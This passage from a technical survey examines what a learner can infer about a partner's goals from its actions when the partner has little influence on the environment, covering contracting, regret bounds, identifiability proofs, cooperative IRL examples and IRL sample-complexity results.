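So far, the learner can steer its partner only by choosing its own actions. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), a *principal* steers an *agent* with payments that depend on the next state. The principal knows the true transition probabilities, while the agent has a different model. The agent bears the cost of its own actions and picks the one that looks most profitable. Unlike the agents in the multi-view decision process, the two have different goals. To get a particular action, the principal considers the non-negative payments that make it the agent's best choice under the agent's model, and chooses those with the lowest expected cost under the true model.

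In a one-step version of the two-state example, the payment a principal must promise depends on how much influence the agent thinks it has. Suppose the principal wants L, and playing +1 costs the agent 0.1 while playing −1 is free. If the agent thinks that +1 raises the chance of L by ε′, the principal must promise at least 0.1/ε′ for reaching L to get it to play +1. An agent that correctly puts ε′ at 0.1 needs a promise of 1. An agent that puts it at 0.5 needs only 0.2, although +1 still raises the chance of L by only 0.1. An agent that thinks it has no influence will not play +1 for any payment.

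Yılmaz and colleagues ran simulations with five states, three actions and three steps, and averaged the results over 20 randomly generated cases. When the agent's model differed from the principal's, the principal promised more but paid out less, and ended up better off than when they shared a model. The agent received less than it expected, and the better-informed principal profited from the agent's mistakes instead of correcting them.

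The principal may also have to infer what the agent believes. In the simulations, it started with 300 candidate models and updated their probabilities after each of 200 episodes. Only the agent's actions were informative about its beliefs, because the states followed the true model whatever the agent believed. With three steps per episode and the agent's model among the candidates, the principal consistently identified that model. With one step per episode, it sometimes settled on wrong models because the agent rarely or never visited some of the states and actions that would have distinguished them. Small errors in the estimated model could still cause large losses. Yılmaz and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work, and their principal knows the agent's costs from the start, so it infers only the agent's beliefs.

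### Partners that change their behaviour

A partner may also have accurate beliefs but change its behavior over time. In the model of Radanovic and colleagues, two agents play T episodes. In each episode, both agents choose a policy without knowing the other's choice, and each sees the other's policy afterward. The learner knows the environment, including the reward, which may depend on the state and both agents' actions. It knows nothing about how the partner picks its policies, except that they do not change too quickly.

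The theorem concerns *regret*: the difference between what the learner's policies earned and what the best single policy would have earned against the same sequence of partner policies. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Radanovic and colleagues' algorithm chooses each new policy from the last Γ episodes, and its regret is at most

A × T/Γ^(3/4) + B × I₂ × ρ₂ × T × Γ.

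Here I₂ is the partner's influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ₂ is the largest change in the partner's policy between consecutive episodes, measured in L1 distance. A and B depend mainly on how quickly the effect of the environment's starting state fades.

The first term is the loss from having limited experience, so it falls as the learner looks further back. The second is the loss from relying on old experience. When the partner's policy changes, the learner's actions lead to different places, so earlier episodes become misleading. This loss rises with Γ and is proportional both to how much the partner changes and to how much its changes affect the transitions.

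If the partner has no influence, the second term is zero. The learner can then use its whole history, and its regret over T episodes grows as T^(1/4), provided that the partner's changes are no larger than about T^(−1/4). For 10,000 episodes, T^(1/4) is 10, before multiplying by the constant. An older method by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour gives T^(1/2), or 100, but doesn't require the partner to change slowly. Its average regret per episode therefore still approaches zero when a partner with no influence behaves erratically.

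In this case, the learner can have regret only because the reward may depend directly on the partner's actions. If the reward depends only on the state and the partner has no influence, the partner affects neither the rewards nor the transitions. A learner that knows both can compute its best policy before the first episode, so it has no regret.

For a partner with some influence, the best Γ balances the two terms. If the partner's changes shrink as T^(−a), with a no greater than 7/4, this Γ is about T^(4a/7), and the limit on regret grows as T^(1 − 3a/7). With a = 1 and 10,000 episodes, both are about 190. Halving the partner's influence lowers the limit by only about a quarter, even if the learner adjusts Γ to match.

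If the changes do not shrink at all, there is probably no efficient solution. Radanovic and colleagues prove that a fast learner with low regret against an abruptly changing partner with full influence would yield a fast method for *learning parities*. In that problem, each example is a string of n bits, labelled by whether the number of 1s in some hidden subset of positions is odd. Some labels are wrong, and the task is to predict new labels almost as well as the best subset would. The best method cited in their paper takes time of order 2^(n/log n), and researchers widely assume that no fast one exists. For partial influence, Radanovic and colleagues establish neither a guarantee nor an impossibility when the partner changes abruptly.

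Low regret does not guarantee a high reward, since even the best policy against a bad partner may earn little. Radanovic and colleagues add a condition called smoothness, which limits how much the partner's choices can reduce what the learner earns by playing its half of an optimal pair of policies. In the two-state example with λ at 0.6 and ε at 0.1, the optimal pair reaches the good state 85% of the time. A learner that plays its half reaches it at least 75% of the time whatever the partner does, which gives it at least 88% of the optimum. As ε goes to zero, this share goes to 100%.

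Finally, the theorem assumes that the effect of the environment's starting state eventually fades under every pair of policies. The corridor doesn't meet this assumption, because a cart that has reached one end stays there.

### Partners of unknown type

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to the learner's real problem, because their learner doesn't know the reward when it meets a new partner. In their model, every partner has a *type*, a short list of numbers that determines both the reward and how the partner behaves. The partner doesn't react to the learner. During development, the learner practises on partners of known type and sees the rewards. After deployment, it meets a partner of unknown type and sees only the partner's actions. It estimates the type and plays the best response to its estimate.

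Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the learner has no estimate of its partner's type and must use one fixed policy for all types, its loss can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. In the two-state example, the safest fixed policy is to toss a coin, which loses 4.5λ whichever state carries the reward. The loss becomes arbitrarily large only if the rewards, or the length of time over which they count, can grow without limit.

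Now suppose the learner has an estimate, and that it is within a distance d of the true type. The theorem needs two assumptions about how much a small error in the type can matter. The reward in any state changes by at most A × r_max × d, where r_max is the largest possible reward. The partner's behaviour in any state changes by at most B × d, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily an observer could tell the two behaviours apart. The learner's loss, compared with knowing the type, is then at most

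A × d × r_max / (1 − γ) + I × √(2Bd) × r_max / (1 − γ)²,

where I is the partner's influence.

The second term covers errors about the partner's behaviour. If the divergence is Bd, a standard inequality limits the L1 distance between the expected policy and the real one to √(2Bd). Combined with the partner's influence, this limits the error in the transition probabilities, and the simulation argument uses that limit to bound the loss. The first term covers errors about the reward. It does not depend on the partner's influence, so it stays the same when the partner has no influence and the second term disappears.

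The first term is too small as printed. Suppose the type is a number θ between −1 and 1, L is worth (1 + θ)/2 and R is worth (1 − θ)/2. Let the partner have no influence, and let λ be 0.6 and γ 0.9. If the true θ is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.01, the learner pursues R when it should pursue L and loses 2.7, but the theorem's bound is only 2.55. The learner underrates L and overrates R, and the two errors add up, so the term needs a factor of two. Lobel and Parr double the error for the same reason when they compare the optimal policies for two different environments. The conference version, *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020), has the same formula. The correction doesn't change the role of influence.

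In the original two-state example, a learner that pursues the wrong state lowers the chance of the good one by λ at every step. The resulting loss is 9λ, or 5.4 when λ is 0.6, and does not depend on the partner's influence, ε. A partner that always errs causes a loss of 9ε, which falls from 0.9 when ε is 0.1 to 0.09 when ε is 0.01.

If the partner is Boltzmann-rational, the behaviour term shrinks even faster than the influence does. Suppose β = 10 and we compare a partner that wants L with one that wants R. At ε = 0.1, each picks its better action 71% of the time, and the behaviour term is 17.4. At ε = 0.01, each picks it only 52% of the time, and the term is 0.18. The term falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value because the influence is a tenth as large and the difference between the two partners' behaviours is also about a tenth as large.

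But if two types of partner behave almost identically, the learner will also struggle to tell which one it has met. The theorem takes the distance d as given and doesn't specify how many observations the learner needs to reduce it. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the estimates were usually worst when different types led to the same behaviour. They point out that the learner could still predict the transitions well in these cases. That keeps the second term small but doesn't reduce the first.

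The other theorems do not fill this gap, because the learners in the models of Dimitrakakis and colleagues and of Radanovic and colleagues know the reward from the start. Together, these results show that a learner loses little by misjudging a weak partner's actions, but they give no reason to think the same is true of misjudging the partner's goal.

### When the assistant does not know the goal

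A more recent theorem does count the reward lost while finding out what the partner wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with its own action. Both then receive a reward that depends on the preference and the two actions.

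The human's action here both earns reward and gives the assistant information about the preference. The most useful signal may not be the action that earns the most by itself. The agents start without a common language, so they also have to work out what each signal means as they interact.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with that of the best pair of fixed policies chosen in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two agents agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions translate into assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2). They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction if RP and NP are different, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory. The obstacle is computational, because there are M^N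 ways to assign M human actions to N preferences, and the agents have to find both a good assignment and the right responses to it.

Unlike the learner in the maze, this assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn by trial and error whether it understood correctly. The guarantee also depends on nature fixing the whole sequence of preferences before play begins. Neither agent can affect which preference comes next, so the human has no influence on the next state by the L1 measure. But the human's actions are still the assistant's only clue to the current preference before it has to respond.

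## What can be proved about a partner with no influence

In the assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's actions are informative because the reward depends on them directly. If the reward depends only on the state, this information disappears. Kleine Büning and colleagues claim, in one sentence of an appendix, that the actions of a partner with no influence then yield no information about the reward. They give no proof, but a proof takes only a few lines and shows which assumptions the claim needs.

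### The proof

A partner has no influence if P(s′ | s, a, b) is the same for every partner action b, whatever the state s and the learner's action a. T(s′ | s, b) is the average of these probabilities over a, weighted by the learner's commitment. Since the probabilities don't depend on b, T doesn't either, under any commitment.

Now take Ng and Russell's test for a feasible reward. Let M be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the partner follows its observed policy, and M_b the matrix when it plays b in every state. A reward r is feasible exactly when

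(M − M_b)(I − γM)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every partner action b.

The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values, and the first bracket compares where the observed policy leads with where b would lead. For a partner with no influence, the first bracket contains only zeros, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and every reward satisfies it.

After several episodes, a reward must pass one such test for each commitment and the partner's reply to it. Each test is again 0 ≥ 0, so the learner can't rule out any reward, no matter how many episodes it plays or how it varies its commitments.

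Even when every reward is feasible, the partner's actions may still carry information about its reward. If its actions don't affect how well it does, an optimal partner can choose any of them, so it might always play +1 when it wants L and −1 when it wants R, just out of habit. Anyone who knew the habit could then infer the reward from the actions, although the feasibility test would still accept every reward. To conclude that the actions carry no information, we have to assume that the partner's way of choosing between equally good actions doesn't depend on its reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues make an assumption of this kind elsewhere in their paper, where the partner breaks ties uniformly at random.

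The result needs no extra assumption if the partner is Boltzmann-rational. The partner's actions don't affect the future, so they all have the same Q-value, and it chooses each of its n actions with probability 1/n. A record of k partner actions then has probability n⁻ᵏ under every reward and every β. A learner using Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's prior probability by this same number and then normalizes, so its posterior equals its prior. The states don't help either, because they depend only on the learner's own policy and chance.

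### Information and computing time

Kleine Büning and colleagues call inferring the reward of a partner with no influence "intractable". Computer scientists usually use that word for problems that a computer could solve in principle but not in a reasonable time, such as finding the best commitment for a partner with wrong beliefs. Here, however, the computation is trivial, and unlimited computing power would not improve the answer.

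The algorithm that Kleine Büning and colleagues propose for optimal partners illustrates this. It considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. It gives each state a random weight, finds the feasible reward with the highest weighted total, and commits to the best policy for that reward. If the partner's behaviour rules nothing out, the algorithm puts the whole reward on the state with the largest random weight. In the two-state example, this guess is right half the time, so on average the learner does no better than if it tossed a coin at every step, and its expected loss is the same in every episode.

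Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average loss falls to zero under the following condition. Whenever a candidate reward would lead the learner to a bad commitment, the partner must have an optimal reply to that commitment that would be suboptimal if the candidate were correct. Seeing this reply would rule the candidate out. A partner with no influence has no such reply, because none of its replies is suboptimal under any reward.

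How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the learner will use it for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between using IRL to imitate an agent and using it to find out what the agent wants. For imitation, a wrong reward is acceptable if it helps to produce the right behaviour. Imitating a partner with no influence is easy, since every policy in the partner's role earns the same reward. But the learner needs the partner's reward to choose its own actions, which do affect how much reward is earned.

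### An exact condition for state-only rewards

Cao and colleagues give a condition that covers partners with and without influence. The partner in their model is also noisy, but it maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it takes its own future randomness into account. If the partner has no influence, its actions don't change the future, so the model is the same as the Boltzmann-rational one.

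They ask which value functions v would leave the partner's choices unchanged if we added them to the true one. These are the functions for which

Σ [T(s′ | s, b) − T(s′ | s, b₀)] v(s′) = 0, for every state s and action b,

where b₀ is any fixed action. Constant functions always satisfy this equation. A state-only reward that explains the behaviour is unique up to a constant exactly when no other functions do.

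In the two-state example, the left-hand side is ε × (v(L) − v(R)), up to sign. If ε is not zero, however small, v must be the same in both states, so a learner that knows the partner's exact policy and β can recover the reward up to a constant. If ε is zero, any v satisfies the equation, and the reward is not identified at all. When ε is tiny but not zero, the learner may need a great many observations to learn the policy accurately enough to recover the reward.

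Every state can be reachable without the partner's behaviour revealing its reward. In the two-state example with ε = 0, the pair keeps moving between L and R, but the partner's choices don't affect the movement. Cao and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has only one action, which may visit every state even though its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward.

These results also let the learner detect that its model of the partner is wrong. If the reward depends only on the state, a noisy policy can favour one action over another only when the actions lead to different futures. A partner with no influence can't change the future, so its policy must be uniform. If it picks one action 70% of the time over a long period, no state-only reward explains its behaviour. The partner may find that action easier, expect the learner to respond to it, or wrongly believe that it has influence.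 The learner can't tell which from the frequencies alone.

### Rewards that depend on the partner's actions

Suppose the reward is r(s, b), so that it depends on the state and on what the partner does there. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a noisy policy π₂ are exactly those of the form

r(s, b) = (1/β) log π₂(b | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, b) v(s′),

where v is any function of the state. If the partner has no influence, the last term is the same for every b. Everything after the logarithm is then a single number k(s) for each state, and a suitable v can make these numbers anything at all. Behaviour therefore determines how the partner's actions compare within a state, but nothing about how one state compares with another.

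Effort costs illustrate this in the two-state example with ε = 0 and β = 10. Playing −1 has no effort cost, while playing +1 has a cost of 0.1 in L and 0.3 in R. The log-odds of −1 against +1 are β times the cost of +1, which is 1 in L and 3 in R. The partner therefore plays −1 about 73% of the time in L and about 95% of the time in R. A learner that knows β can calculate the exact costs from these probabilities. If it doesn't know β, it can still infer that the cost of +1 is three times as high in R as in L.

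But the percentages for the partner's actions would be the same whatever L and R were worth, because a state's value adds the same amount to both actions and cancels out. Knowing the effort costs more precisely therefore doesn't reduce how much a learner loses by pursuing the wrong state.

When the partner has influence, watching it in a second environment can fill this gap. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing one expert leaves one number per state undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward determines these numbers up to a single constant if the experts' environments or discount factors differ in the right way. Two experts without influence never meet this condition. Adding any number k(s) to every action's reward in state s leaves their choices unchanged in every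 environment, so the numbers stay undetermined however many environments the learner creates.

The learner can infer more if it knows something about how rewards in different states are related. Suppose the office worker with the disconnected thermostat knows that the dial does nothing, but can put on a jumper, which feels like two extra degrees. The worker's discomfort is the gap between the temperature they feel and the one they prefer, so the jumper reduces it when the room is more than one degree colder than the preferred temperature. If the worker wears the jumper at 18 and 20 degrees but not at 22, the preferred temperature is between 21 and 23 degrees. A learner that controls the heating then knows roughly what temperature to aim for, even though the worker never changed the room's temperature.

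Without the assumption about discomfort, the learner would know only that the worker prefers a jumper to no jumper at 20 degrees, not whether the worker prefers 20 degrees to 22. The example also depends on treating the jumper as an action. If we recorded it in the state instead, the reward would depend only on the state, but the worker would have an influence of 2. The behaviour and the inference would be the same under either description.

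### Two players whose rewards depend on each other's actions

In a Markov game, several players act in the same environment, and each player's reward may depend on everyone's actions. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies what an outside observer can infer from such a game.

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If an observer sees both reliably hunting stag, this shows only that each prefers stag to hare when the other hunts stag. The payoffs for every other combination could be almost anything. The observed behaviour even fits games with quite different equilibria, such as one in which a player should hunt stag whatever the other does.

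Noisy play reveals more. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds to the other's policy with Boltzmann-rational noise, so every action has a nonzero probability, and its log-odds indicate how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. But a player chooses before knowing what the other will do, so its choices reflect only the *average* reward of each action over the other player's choices. For example, if two players with exactly opposed interests each have three actions in a single-state game, there are nine payoffs to infer, but the two policies supply only four independent numbers.

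Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider rewards that split into one part for each player's action: R(s, a, b) = R(s, a) + R(s, b). In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they treat the action rewards in a state as the unknowns in a system of linear equations. With |A| actions, the system's matrix has rank |A| − 1, so the system determines the action rewards up to one constant. The equations also contain the values of future states, which are not directly observable. For a player with no influence these values cancel, so, as in the effort example, action rewards can be compared exactly within each state, but one constant per state remains undetermined.

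Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, add the kind of assumption that made the jumper informative. They also study noisy play in zero-sum games, but they assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the two actions, and the observer has to find the weights. If one player has m actions and the other has n, the log-odds of their actions give m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when d of these equations are linearly independent.

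When each agent has five actions, there are eight equations, so the observer can recover at most eight weights, compared with 25 payoffs. More observations make the equations more accurate but don't add new ones. When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues' method returns a set of possible payoffs. As the data grow, this set converges to all the payoffs that fit the true equilibrium and stay within a size limit, not to a single point.

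In a Markov game, the same weights apply in every state, so the observer can combine the equations from all of them. Liao and colleagues first recover the Q-values at each step and then subtract the value of future steps to get the rewards. They state that the reward at a given step is unique exactly when the rank is d at that step and at every later one.

However, the rank can never be d under their assumptions. They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the same features. Probabilities add up to 1, so some weighting of the features equals 1 for every state and every pair of actions. That weighting cancels in the equations, which use only differences between actions. The rank is therefore at most d − 1, and behaviour can determine the reward at each step only up to a constant, which is harmless because it is the same in every state.

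A more serious limitation here is that both players in these games know the reward, and the observer learns from both. A learner that doesn't know the reward can't learn anything about it from its own actions, so it has only the partner's n − 1 equations per state. If the partner also has no influence, any feature that doesn't vary with the partner's action drops out of these equations. The learner can then find out what a state is worth only if the same weights also affect how the partner's actions compare, as the preferred temperature did in the jumper example.

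### A learner that reacts

The proof also assumed that the learner's policy depends only on the state, which is how Kleine Büning and colleagues define commitments. If the learner instead responds to the partner's actions, the partner can affect the world through the learner.

Take the two-state example with ε = 0 again, and suppose the learner announces that it will always copy the partner's last action. If the partner plays +1 now, the learner plays +1 at the next step, and this makes L more likely at the step after that. Compared with −1, the partner's +1 raises the probability of L two steps from now by λ. If L is the good state, the difference in value between the two actions is therefore

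γ²λ.

With λ and γ both at 0.9, this is 0.729. A Boltzmann-rational partner with β = 10 then has log-odds of about 7.3 in favour of the better action, and takes the worse one about once in 1,470 choices. A learner initially undecided between L and R would be 99.9% sure after seeing one action. If the learner had committed to a policy that ignores the partner, the log-odds would be zero.

Other ways of reacting give the partner more or less of a reason to choose carefully:

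| What the learner does | Value difference between the partner's two actions | Log-odds | Chance of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the partner | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Copies the last action one time in ten, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.073 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Copies the action from ten steps ago | 0.28 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Copies the last action | 0.73 | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| Repeats the partner's first action for the whole episode | 7.3 (first action only) | 73 | practically 100% |

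This doesn't contradict the proof. To describe a copying learner as following a policy that depends only on the state, we have to include the partner's last action in the state. The partner then controls part of the next state completely, and its influence is 2.

The copying learner doesn't need to work out the reward. With an optimal partner, it makes the right choice at every step except the first, when it has nothing to copy and tosses a coin. Excluding the starting state, the pair earns 8.15 in total, compared with 8.55 if the learner knew the reward and 4.5 if it tossed a coin at every step.

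The value difference γ²λ and the loss from pursuing the wrong state, 9λ, are both proportional to the *learner's* influence λ. The copied partner therefore has more reason to choose carefully when a mistake about the reward would cause a larger loss. A partner that acts only through its own influence ε may have no such reason, because ε can be zero while λ is large.

These results require the partner to know that the learner is copying it, because inference depends on the influence the partner believes it has. If the partner thinks the learner ignores it, the partner chooses at random, and the learner copies random choices.

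A partner might also expect the learner to react between episodes. Kleine Büning and colleagues' learner changes its commitment based on what it has seen, but their partner treats each episode separately. A more far-sighted partner could accept a worse result now to steer the learner later. But a partner with no influence can't steer the learner described above, because that learner's random guesses don't depend on anything the partner does. The learner would need a different rule for interpreting the partner's actions.

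### Acting in order to inform

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models a human and a robot who both see the state and each other's actions at every step, and who can each respond to anything that has happened so far. Both receive the human's reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is a separate goal.

The paper proves that there is always a best pair of policies in which both agents need only the current state and the robot's belief about the reward. The belief works like an extra part of the state, and the human's actions can change it even when they change nothing else.

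An example with office supplies shows how this can affect the human's choices. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each item, worth 1 in total, the robot concludes that the human has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

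Making two staples and getting 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each and getting 50 more of each is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5. Standard IRL assumes that people act like experts working alone, but this example proves that doing so is not always the best way to teach.

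In this version, deliberately informing the robot adds little on average, because even a human who ignores the robot reveals whether θ is above or below 0.5. The pair earns 69.3 if the human takes the robot into account and 69.0 if not.

If the human's two items are instead thrown away, they are worth nothing, so a human who ignores the robot has no reason to prefer one combination to another. The robot then learns nothing and makes 50 of each, which earns the pair 50. A human who wants to inform the robot behaves almost as before, making one of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. The pair then earns 67.8 on average, as much as if the robot had known θ from the start. Deliberately informing the robot is therefore most valuable when the human's actions have no direct consequences.

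Communicating through actions is also most fragile when the actions have no other effect. When the items have some value, two staples naturally suggest a preference for staples. When the items go into the bin, the human could just as well use two staples to mean "make paperclips", and the pair would earn the same if the robot understood, so the agents need to agree on what the actions mean. If the robot ignores the human, the human has no reason to choose carefully, and if the human chooses at random, the robot is right to ignore those choices. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the agents can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and leaves open how they would reach agreement by themselves. The copying learner solves this by announcing its rule in advance.

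The paper also tests informative behaviour in a simulated grid, where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated human steers a robot for the first half of the trial, and the robot then acts alone from a random starting position. In one illustrated case, a human who acts like an expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that area is. A human who chooses a route to inform the robot visits both valuable areas, and the robot estimates the reward much more accurately. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot lost less reward after informative routes than after expert ones, whether there were three or ten features to learn.

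The robot in this experiment used ordinary IRL, which did not account for the human trying to teach it. It could still learn from the human because the human's route determined which areas the pair visited, so different routes fitted different rewards. If the human had no influence, the same robot would learn nothing, however carefully the human tried to inform it. This is because ordinary IRL treats the human as acting alone, and without influence, every action would then be equally likely under every reward.

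## How many actions an observer needs when the partner has little influence

How much an observer learns from a partner with little influence depends on how reliably the partner acts. In the two-state example, where the partner's action shifts the probability of L by ε, one action by an optimal partner reveals which state carries the reward for any ε above 0, even one in a million, because shrinking ε doesn't change which action is best. If ε is 0, no number of actions is enough.

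In larger environments, shrinking the partner's influence can change its best action, because it affects what the pair can achieve later. But an optimal partner still responds to any difference in value between actions, however small, while a Boltzmann-rational partner responds less as the difference shrinks.

Imitation learning, in which the learner copies an expert's policy without inferring a reward, has a similar contrast. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists lower bounds by Foster and colleagues on the number of demonstrations needed to come within g of the expert's performance. The bounds grow as 1/g if the expert always picks the same action in a given state, and as 1/g² if the expert's choices are random.

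### From influence to information

Kleine Büning and colleagues' definitions let us derive, in three steps, how quickly the information decreases as the partner's influence shrinks. They do not state this rate themselves.

1. Let I be the partner's influence and v the difference in value between the best and worst states. Switching the partner's action moves at most I/2 of probability between next states, so the Q-values of two actions differ by at most γIv/2.
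2. A Boltzmann-rational partner's log-odds between two actions are β times the difference in their Q-values. They are therefore at most c = βγIv/2.
3. Now compare two candidate rewards, one of which is correct. Each action the learner sees changes the log of the likelihood ratio between them. If c limits the log-odds under both candidates, the average change in favour of the correct one is at most c²/2.

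The information per action therefore falls at least as fast as the square of the influence. In the two-state example, the square arises because, when c is small, each action barely changes the odds between the two rewards, and actions that point to the wrong reward are almost as common as those that point to the right one.

In that example, I/2 is ε and v is 1. With β at 10 and γ at 0.9, the log-odds are 9ε. If p is the chance that the partner picks the better action, the log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of 9ε × (2p − 1) per action. A likelihood ratio of 99 to 1 requires a log-likelihood ratio of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99.

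| ε | Influence | Log-odds | Chance of the better action | Actions for an expected 99-to-1 ratio | Actions for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 61.1% | 46 | 105 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 51.1% | 4,540 | 10,700 |

The last column is higher because the evidence varies from run to run. With ε at 0.05, a learner that stops after 46 actions still favours the wrong state about 6% of the time.

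The learner need not wait for certainty before it acts. Suppose it always pursues the state that the partner's actions favour so far, tosses a coin if they are tied, and updates after every action. Suppose too that the partner doesn't take these updates into account. Over an unlimited run, the learner then pursues the wrong state on an average of

1 / (2(2p − 1)²)

steps. This is about 10 steps when ε is 0.05 and about 990 when ε is 0.005. Each of them lowers the chance of reaching the good state by λ, so with λ at 0.5 the total loss is about 5 in the first case and nearly 500 in the second. A wrong action by the partner, by contrast, lowers that chance only by ε. Making the partner ten times weaker therefore makes its mistakes ten times cheaper, but makes finding out its goal about a hundred times more expensive.

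Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open how the learner's regret depends on the environment, but they expect the learner's power over the transitions to matter. It does in this example, where the loss is proportional to λ. The loss also depends on the partner's influence, growing as 1/ε² for small ε.

### Lasting consequences and fixed tolerances

A weak partner reveals more if its actions have lasting consequences, because v is then larger. Suppose the pair stays for the rest of the episode in whichever of L and R it reaches first. The good state is then worth 10 more than the bad one, rather than 1 more. With ε at 0.005, the log-odds of the partner's first action rise from 0.045 to 0.45, so 46 such actions are enough. Only the first action in each episode is informative, so the learner needs 46 episodes. The original example needs 4,540 actions, which take about 454 episodes at an average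 of ten informative actions per episode.

The calculation also assumes that β stays the same as the influence shrinks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann model describes a person who accepts a given average shortfall from the best option and is otherwise as random as possible. If that shortfall stays fixed as the influence shrinks, β changes.

Suppose the partner accepts an average shortfall of 0.01 per choice. When ε is 0.05, a wrong action has a shortfall of 0.045, so the partner can choose wrongly 22% of the time. The observer then needs about 7 actions to reach an expected ratio of 99 to 1, compared with 46 actions when β is 10. If ε is below about 0.022, even random choices have an average shortfall of less than 0.01. The partner then has no reason to choose carefully, and the observer learns nothing from its actions, even though the partner's influence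 is not zero.

### Which state is better, and by how much

If the learner knows β, it can also use a noisy partner's mistakes to estimate how much better one state is than the other, which it can't do with an optimal partner's choices. When the true difference in reward between L and R is 1, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 450 actions if ε is 0.5, 2,100 if it is 0.05 and 198,000 if it is 0.005.

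The observer needs the fewest actions, about 230, when ε is roughly 0.27. A partner with more influence makes too few mistakes for the observer to tell how much it cares, while the choices of a partner with less influence are too close to random.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their expert is noisy and gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, but the bonus makes no difference in the two-state example. The error in the estimated weights depends on the *curvature*, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The squared error multiplied by the curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate, even if the learner knows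 roughly what the weights are.

When the curvature is low, the learner needs more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. If the curvature in some direction is zero, the demonstrations don't identify the weights in that direction. In the two-state example, the curvature is proportional to ε² when ε is small, so halving the influence quadruples the number of observations needed.

The choice of method can greatly increase the number of actions an observer needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study min-max IRL, which looks for a reward under which a noisy expert would encounter each feature as often as the real expert did. If the reward depends only on the state, this method uses only the states the pair visited, not the actions that led to them. When the partner has little influence, those states depend mostly on chance and the learner's own actions. If ε is 0.05 and the learner chooses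 its actions by coin toss, min-max IRL needs about 400 times as many observations as a method that fits the partner's actions directly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that fitting the actions by maximum likelihood would remove this inefficiency. But when transitions are random, the fitting problem is not convex in general, so a search may end at a poor solution. They leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

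### Guarantees that assume a margin

Some of the best-known sample-size results for IRL assume a minimum *margin* between the best action and the rest. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scale the reward so that its absolute values sum to 1. The margin m is then the smallest amount by which the optimal action beats any other action in any state. (They write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the partner's reliability.) With n states and k actions, their method needs on the order of

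(n² / m²) × log(nk)

samples to find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal. As the margin approaches zero, the number of samples becomes infinite.

Low influence makes the margin m small. By the same reasoning as in step 1, m is at most I / (2(1 − γ)), and in the two-state example it equals ε. Halving the influence therefore halves the largest possible margin and quadruples the number of samples needed.

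*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that the dependence on the margin is unavoidable. It constructs a family of problems in which the margin is at most the Euclidean distance between the two actions' next-state probabilities, divided by √(n − 2). In these problems, any method needs on the order of log n / (n²m²) samples.

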